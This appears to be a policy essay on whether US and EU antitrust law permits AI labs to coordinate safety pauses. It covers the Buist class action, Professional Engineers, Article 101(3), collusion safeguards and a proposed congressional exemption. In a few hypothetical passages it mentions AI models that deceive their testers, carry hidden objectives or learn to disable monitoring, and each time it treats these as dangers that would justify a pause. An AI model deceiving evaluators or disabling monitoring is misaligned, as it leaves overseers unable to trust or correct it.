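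Damages would be hard to calculate even if the labs had clearly slowed down. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a pact makes the service worth $1 a month less to them. They lose $120 million in a year, which would mean $360 million in trebled damages. To prove the $1 loss, the plaintiffs would have to estimate the quality and price of models that nobody built. If the pact also lowered prices, as the earlier model of quality competition suggests it might, damages could be zero under the usual measure, which counts the extra price customers paid but not losses from lower quality.

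So far, the reported disputes have mostly been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private decision-maker resolves a dispute instead of a court. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had opposed both efforts. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself. The ruling kept the company in the case alongside its rivals but did not decide whether they had made an agreement.

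SpaceXAI would have good reason to want a separate case, because each member of a price-fixing conspiracy is liable for all the losses the conspiracy causes. Even if every Grok subscriber had to go to arbitration, SpaceXAI would still face claims from its rivals' customers, such as a ChatGPT subscriber who has never used Grok and so never accepted its terms.

Courts have refused to send two other chatbot disputes to arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) explains that a judge in the same federal district refused on 22 October to send a Grok subscriber's complaint about automatic renewals to arbitration. She found that the sign-up page he used in March 2025 did not display the terms prominently enough. A subscriber who joined through a different page might still be bound. Law360 reported that the judge in a suit by ChatGPT users against Microsoft also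 refused arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The *Buist* plaintiffs could likewise avoid arbitration and then have their case dismissed under *Twombly*.

### Watching a rival's pause

The labs can also argue from *Brooke Group* that if a firm may lawfully watch a rival's price and match it, a lab should be free to watch a rival's pause and match that. Nothing in Section 1 treats output or timing as more sensitive than price. A lab also has a better innocent explanation for matching its rival than a petrol station does, because a rival's pause may reveal a danger in the lab's own models.

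This argument protects labs that respond to what they see, but not labs that exchange assurances. Suppose lab A announces that it has stopped a training run because the model deceived its testers. Lab B finds the same fault in its own model and stops as well. B has acted alone, even if it was glad that A would not overtake it. But if B calls A before stopping to ask how long the pause will last, and A replies that it will wait until B is ready, A has given B an assurance and the argument no longer protects them.

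A public announcement that a lab addresses to its rivals is harder to classify, as in the airline cases. Labs can reduce the risk by describing the fault and their response to it, without saying what they hope competitors will do.

The argument also rebuts only part of the *Buist* complaint. The plaintiffs rely mainly on executives' public statements to one another, since there has been no general pause for the labs to match.

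### If a court found an agreement

If the plaintiffs could prove that the labs had agreed to slow down, they would want the court to apply the per se rule, under which the labs could not defend the slowdown by pointing to its benefits. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the principle that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits among competitors under that rule.

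That case gives the labs some room to argue. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which organises American college sport, had limited how many football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court called this a limit on output but still applied the rule of reason, because college teams cannot offer a football season without agreeing on some restraints. It held the limits unlawful because they had raised prices and reduced the number of broadcasts without enough benefit to competition.

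AI labs do not need one another in this way, since each can build and sell a model alone. They could argue that unrestrained competition might destroy the market for everyone, but that argument concerns the danger of the product, not whether rivals must cooperate to produce it. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pact once a court has classified it as a naked output restriction, meaning one that serves no legitimate joint project.

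The same firm cites *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), in which lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Supreme Court still applied the per se rule.

The labs would have a stronger case if the restraint were ancillary to a real collaboration. Suppose four labs fund a common testing centre that can examine whether each new model could help attack power grids. They agree not to release a model during its three weeks of tests. The delay gives the centre time to finish testing, and each lab can train as fast as it likes in the meantime. The centre could do its work without a further agreement to halve training budgets. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between labs that agree to slow down together and labs that fund safety research jointly while each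 sets its own development schedule.

Courts usually judge an ancillary restraint under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs first have to show that the restraint harmed competition. The labs must then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiffs can still win by showing that the labs could have achieved that benefit with a less restrictive arrangement. A three-week delay might fail this last step if the centre could finish its tests in one week.

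Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed another way to reach the rule of reason in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. He observed that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated the standards of learned professions more leniently than agreements among ordinary businesses. A body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could prohibit its members from building unsafe AI. O'Keefe identified three conditions for lenient treatment:

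- A professional body must issue the standard.
- The standard must not directly affect price or output.
- It must aim to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of professional work.

A rule that engineers must test a model for hidden objectives before release might qualify, but a ban on training models above a certain size probably would not, because it restricts output directly. The market failure is also somewhat different. O'Keefe's example is a client who cannot judge the service, whereas the worst harm from AI could fall on people who never bought it. A standard would also bind few labs unless most of their engineers belonged to the professional body and feared losing their membership.

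O'Keefe argued that this approach gives the labs a respectable case for rule-of-reason treatment. He did not claim that a court would agree to apply that standard, or that the labs would win if it did.

### The safety defence

The most serious obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead).

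The Court's ruling did not depend on bad engineering being harmless. It noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people if they are badly made. An exception for dangerous goods and services, it reasoned, would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a judge could not uphold a restraint on the ground that competition was bad for the public in a particular industry.

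Felstead suggests that a court might still treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of those who would suffer it are not parties to any sale. The scale of the harm is the stronger reason. The Court had already considered harm to outsiders, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer. But an engineering failure usually leaves time to punish the firm responsible and learn from its mistake, and an AI catastrophe might not.

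The labs could also argue that safety benefits competition. Customers who can't judge a model's safety may be reluctant to use it, so a common testing standard could increase demand. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. An appeals court took a fairly generous view of such benefits in *Brown University* (1993), a case about universities that had jointly set students' financial aid. It held that the trial court should have considered whether the arrangement gave poorer students more choice. This reasoning is a better fit for a standard that helps customers choose between models than for a capability limit that denies them the best ones.

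The Supreme Court seemed unwilling to go further in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). College sport's governing body defended limits on payments to athletes partly by citing its educational and social aims. The justices unanimously refused to exempt it from ordinary antitrust analysis and suggested that it take such arguments to Congress.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much room this leaves. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an anonymous survey of experts. One contributor said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm, and feared that accepting safety as a defense would invite firms to plead many other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive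 standards.

*Allied Tube* (1988) is an example of what the second contributor feared. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to attend a fire safety association's annual meeting and vote against approving plastic conduit, a competing product. The Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability. The labs would therefore face less antitrust risk if people without a commercial interest in the outcome wrote their testing standard.

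Even a good safety defence might come too late to encourage a pact. Felstead points out that a lab could face years of litigation, including class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow the federal agencies' policy. A court would also judge the pact after the event. If the pact had worked, no catastrophe would have occurred, and the labs would have to prove that they had prevented one.

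### Concerted practices in Europe

EU law also allows firms to follow their rivals. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that each company must decide its own conduct, but may adapt intelligently to what competitors are doing or seem likely to do. But Article 101 of the EU treaty covers more than US law, because it prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. Under the court's test, firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

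When authorities have evidence only of parallel conduct, they have to exclude other plausible explanations. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Commission had inferred a concerted practice partly from pulp producers' quarterly price announcements. The court overturned most of that decision, finding that customers wanted the announcements early and that the structure of the market could explain why prices moved together. Labs that paused in the same month after the Hugging Face attack could point to the attack as an explanation at least as good.

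The rule changes once firms are in contact. A single meeting can then be enough to show coordination, as in *T-Mobile Netherlands*. A company can protect itself by publicly distancing itself from the plan. Zuckerberg's open disagreement with a common slowdown would therefore help Meta, while a lab that stayed silent in talks about pace would have little protection.

Public announcements can also raise competition concerns in Europe. The Commission investigated container shipping lines that regularly published intended price increases several weeks in advance. It was concerned that the lines were using the announcements to test one another's intentions, since customers could not rely on figures that the lines might later change. In 2016, fourteen lines promised to publish fuller, binding prices closer to the date they took effect, and the Commission closed the case without deciding whether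 they had broken the law. By the same reasoning, a lab would face less legal risk by announcing a firm release date than a tentative one.

Companies can breach Article 101(1), which prohibits anticompetitive agreements, even if their motives are good. Ireland's main beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, so they agreed on a plan to cut the industry's capacity by about 25%. The companies that stayed would pay those that left. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the plan had an anticompetitive object even if the processors also wanted to rescue a struggling industry. They could rely on the plan's benefits only to seek an exemption under Article 101(3).

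Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The parties do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

EU law gives the labs a clearer route to a lawful agreement than US law does. In a decision published in 2000, for example, the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of the European market to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. Buyers would pay more for a machine but less for electricity. The Commission also counted the benefits of lower pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

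The labs could argue that their customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose a ceiling costs European users €2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost them €1 trillion. The ceiling is worth its cost to them if it lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. But the labs would need evidence for that estimate, which is much harder to get than a measurement of the electricity a washing machine uses.

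The labs would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. A ban on releasing models that fail a specific security test resembles the washing machine agreement, because it removes the worst products and leaves firms free to improve the rest. A ceiling on general capability would keep out the most capable models and limit how far firms could improve the others. If all the leading labs stopped training, they would find it hard to satisfy the fourth condition, since they would have ended competition to build better models.

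UK law has a similar prohibition and the same four conditions for an exemption. Neither the European Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority is known to have taken a public position on AI pacing. For agreements to combat climate change, the UK authority's 2023 guidance lets firms count the benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to their own customers. The guidance covers only environmental agreements, but if the authority applied the same reasoning to AI, the labs could count the safety of people who never use their models.

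## Safeguards against collusive side effects

A pause and a cartel both depend on members agreeing on terms, checking that everyone keeps to them, and penalising anyone who does not. Any safeguard that makes a joint slowdown less useful for collusion can therefore also make it less effective for safety.

Suppose four labs sign a contract to stop training any model that fails a computer-intrusion test. An evaluator reports breaches to all four, and a lab that breaks the contract forfeits a deposit of $500 million. A cautious antitrust lawyer would tell them to drop the deposit, then the reports, and finally the contract. That would leave only four statements of good intentions, which might achieve little, since no lab paused after the open letter of 2023 called for a pause.

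Some safeguards weaken a cartel more than a pause, because labs that fear a disaster need less threat of punishment to keep to an agreement than labs that only want to save money. Choosing these safeguards can ease the conflict between preventing collusion and sustaining a pause. Labs can also ease it by leaving the terms, checks and penalties to a public authority that does not profit from the restraint.

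### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | What it weakens in a cartel | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger tied to a named danger** | Terms: labs cannot slow everything they sell | It misses dangers that nobody named |
| **Automatic expiry** | Punishment: a defector has less future profit to lose | The pause may end before the repair |
| **Reports to a public body instead of rivals** | Monitoring, and retaliation by rivals | Other labs hear of a danger later |
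| **Safety staff walled off from pricing and product planning** | Monitoring: those who could use a rival's secrets don't see them | Product teams may not learn why a model is dangerous |
| **Open membership** | Terms: more firms have to agree | More people could leak dangerous details |
| **Separate decisions on price and launch** | Terms: labs settle less in common | Labs may rush to launch once a pause ends |
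| **Published reasons** | Terms: a false pretext is easier to expose | Details of a fault can help attackers |

Automatic expiry is the safeguard that best separates cartels from safety pacts. In the earlier example, labs that care only about profit will hold back only if their discount factor is at least 0.625. Suppose it is 0.9, but the pact lapses after each period unless a public body renews it, and the labs think renewal is 50% likely. Their effective discount factor is then 0.45, which is too low to sustain the pact. A lab that also expects to lose 3 from an accident in a race needs a discount factor of only 0.25, so it would still comply. With these figures, any chance of renewal between 28% and 69% would break up the purely commercial pact but preserve one among labs with that moderate fear of an accident.

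If the labs could renew the pact themselves, they could make renewal almost certain, and an expiry date would achieve little. The public body also needs its own evidence on whether the danger remains, because labs that profit from a pause have a reason to report slow progress in fixing the problem.

A narrow trigger limits how much a cartel could gain from a pause. If labs stop work only on models that complete at least 60 of 100 computer-intrusion tasks, they still have to compete on translation. But this trigger would not cover other dangers, such as a model that deceives its testers. The labs could be allowed to stop for two weeks over a danger the trigger does not cover, after which a public body would have to add that danger to the trigger or end the pause.

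A public body that receives the labs' reports can warn other developers about a danger without passing on the training figures that a cartel would want. For example, it might tell them that a certain training method can teach models to disable monitoring, without naming the lab that found this. It would have to act quickly, because a warning that takes two months may come too late. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. Gold Eagle could be a model for wider reporting.

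Abbott recommends firewalls, independent administrators and clean rooms, where only selected people can see sensitive data. These suit routine exchanges of jailbreaks, which security staff can act on alone, but are less suited to a pause, because the chief executive who orders it usually also has the final say on prices and launches. The safety team could tell the executive only which model to hold back and which tests it must pass before release, but with so few frontier labs, the executive might still guess which rival had the same problem.

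Open membership needs care because competition from outsiders limits what a cartel can earn. Joining an exchange of safety warnings helps a developer protect its customers, but if it must also join the slowdown, it stops competing with the labs that started it. Outsiders should therefore be able to receive warnings and use the common tests without promising to slow down. This is less safe if an outsider has the dangerous model, because only a law could then make it stop.

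Separate launch decisions preserve the reward for making a model safe first, because each lab would leave the pause when its own model passed the safety test, without waiting for the others. If the labs also published the danger that prompted the pause, the test and the condition for resuming, outsiders could check whether the pause had lasted too long. The labs would not need to publish the details of an attack or the start date of the next training run.

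These safeguards do not remove every collusive side effect. Slower innovation makes it easier for labs to keep prices high even if they never discuss prices, and the main protection against that is to keep the slowdown short.

### Legal routes by degree of state supervision

The labs can get legal protection in several ways, and Miller argued that the existing ones allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The table lists the main American routes, starting with the one that involves the most state supervision.

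| Route | State supervision | Legal protection | Use for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statutory duty** | Law sets the terms, and officials enforce them | Full, for what the law requires | Good, if lawmakers choose the right limit |
| **Defense Production Act agreement** | Officials sponsor, approve and monitor it | A defence for firms that follow its terms | Possible, if slowing down serves national defence |
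| **Business review letter** | The Justice Department examines a specific plan in advance | A statement of the department's current intentions | Limited, and often slow |
| **Proposed new exemption** | Labs notify officials, who can go to court | A defence that the labs have to prove | Good, but open to misuse |
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | Labs notify officials of a joint venture | Rule of reason, and no treble damages | Poor, because it excludes limits on output |
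| **Agency guidelines** | None over a particular plan | Guidance on how the agencies read the law | Poor, unless they address pauses |

A statutory duty removes the need for an agreement between labs. If Congress required a 60-day wait before a new model could help develop its successors, every lab covered by the law would have to wait, so none would need its rivals to promise to do the same.

American law does not yet go this far. A California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These duties could reveal dangers, but they do not set a common pace for developers. A draft federal bill would add audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June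 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Competitors who restrain trade through a state board are immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015), a board controlled by practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court refused the board immunity because the state had not supervised it. A state board of lab executives that set the pace of AI development would need the same supervision. The Trump administration has considered a federal AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Its value as a safeguard would depend on how closely officials reviewed the labs' decisions.

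The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the closest model for a supervised pact. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chair of the FTC, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The Justice Department and the FTC then monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it. Firms that follow its terms have a defence against antitrust claims unless their purpose was to break antitrust law.

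The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more equipment to hospitals, whereas an AI pause would hold products back. Officials would have to argue that a slower pace protects the country, and a president who rejected a slowdown is unlikely to let them. Five years is also far too long for a pause over a single fault.

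The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits a joint testing centre better than a pause. If the labs have notified the government of their venture, the Act limits claimants to their actual losses. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act does not cover agreements that restrict output. Just Security adds that it rarely suits urgent exchanges between researchers, who have no time to set up a formal venture.

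### Letters and guidelines

The Justice Department relaunched its business review letters on 8 July 2026, inviting companies to ask whether it would challenge a plan. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, use the two events to illustrate the value and limits of such guidance. The 1987 letter lasted 39 years, so these letters can be valuable, but a lab that had built a long-term pact around one could lose its protection if the department withdrew it.

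A letter also cannot stop a private lawsuit and often takes months to obtain. It would work best for something the labs can plan in advance, such as a testing centre with fixed rules on what its staff may tell each lab. It would be little use to a lab that discovers a dangerous capability and wants its rivals to stop training within days.

General guidelines could help with smaller decisions, but the labs have had none since December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Between February and April 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. They were still revising it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), in which several antitrust experts asked for the safety zones to be restored. The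 agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines since.

Officials often cite a joint statement on cybersecurity from April 2014 as a model. Companies had hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers warned that talking to competitors was risky. The Justice Department and the FTC replied that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. A similar statement on AI could clear the exchange of jailbreaks within weeks, but a joint limit on the pace of development would remain as risky as before.

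The statement did not settle the matter even for cybersecurity. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gave companies an exemption that also covers private lawsuits. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what companies were allowed to do, but it made them far more certain of it. Supporters of an AI exemption want to repeat this sequence of a statement followed by a law, and to cover coordinated delays as well as information sharing.

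### The exemption before Congress

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Banks's office presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026), but the bill would also protect labs that coordinate delays in developing or releasing models.

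An earlier House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed letting companies exchange information to reduce six kinds of risk, including AI-assisted weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human oversight. Companies could also coordinate to delay or limit training, testing or release if they first told the attorney general and the FTC which risk they meant to reduce and what they would restrict. A Senate version, printed after *Senate Resolution 801* in the Congressional Record (2026), required notice only to the attorney general.

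The House text includes several of the safeguards above. Labs would need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned. A lab that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the exchange had served another purpose. The agencies could ask a court to stop the cooperation.

The text has weaknesses too:

- A coordinated delay has no expiry date, and the labs could begin it as soon as they had sent the notice, without waiting for approval.
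- The agencies would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers could not check the reasons for a delay.
- One of the six risks is AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to weapons, loss of oversight or damage to infrastructure. Labs might argue that this applies to almost any new frontier model.
- The text expressly rules out price fixing and boycotts only for exchanges of information, and does not repeat the ban for coordinated delays. Price fixing would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but labs might claim a security purpose for cutting off a developer that refused to pause.

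The labs might also get less legal certainty than they hope for. The House text grants no immunity if either agency determines that the labs are unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. It protects the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, but does not mention penalties for a lab that breaks the agreement. A court might therefore protect the talks that led to a pause but not the deposit that made the labs keep to it.

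Felstead's proposal is stricter in some respects. He would amend the law on joint research to allow limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and would apply only to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. Adding an expiry date and a published summary of each notice to the House text would bring it much closer to his proposal, with little loss of safety.

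### Who wants an exemption, and why

Just Security's case for the bill rests on situations where one lab's caution achieves little. If several American labs have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them to copy their abilities, so a lab that delays a wide release would lose customers without protecting the technology. Labs might also want to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access requested in a presidential order, but each may fear falling behind if it acts alone. The first problem is hard to solve without coordination, but Congress could solve the second by requiring the same access period from every lab.

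Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and relief from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in September. Regulation can make it expensive for newcomers to enter a market, and an exemption can let existing firms stop competing with one another, so each makes the other more profitable. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance, however, and in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines.

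His suspicion is easier to understand if the companies want more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's antitrust division until it has a permanent head, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and promised that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) noted that the Senate had yet to vote on the president's nominee for the post, Adam Candeub, who may take a different view.

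Two enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, argued that AI firms do not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products.

Kanter's argument is persuasive about exchanging jailbreaks or test methods, but it does not make a joint slowdown lawful. He replies that the labs don't need one. Supporters of the bill disagree with him less about antitrust law than about whether each lab can be careful enough while its rivals race. They can also cite *Buist* as evidence that friendly officials cannot protect labs from private claims.

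Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law that new technology has made obsolete. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The survey was anonymous and gave no exact counts, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

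Congress still grants antitrust exemptions. In September the Senate voted 77 to 22 for one covering college sport, five years after the Supreme Court suggested that the sport's governing body take its case to Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The separate AI bill has moved more slowly than the college sport bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on it after its introduction, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

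The next Congress may prefer direct regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a Democratic rewrite of a federal AI bill that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the exemption, will co-chair a new House group that plans to help write AI laws. Labs could obey an audit requirement without the exemption, but they would still need one to agree among themselves on how to respond to the results.
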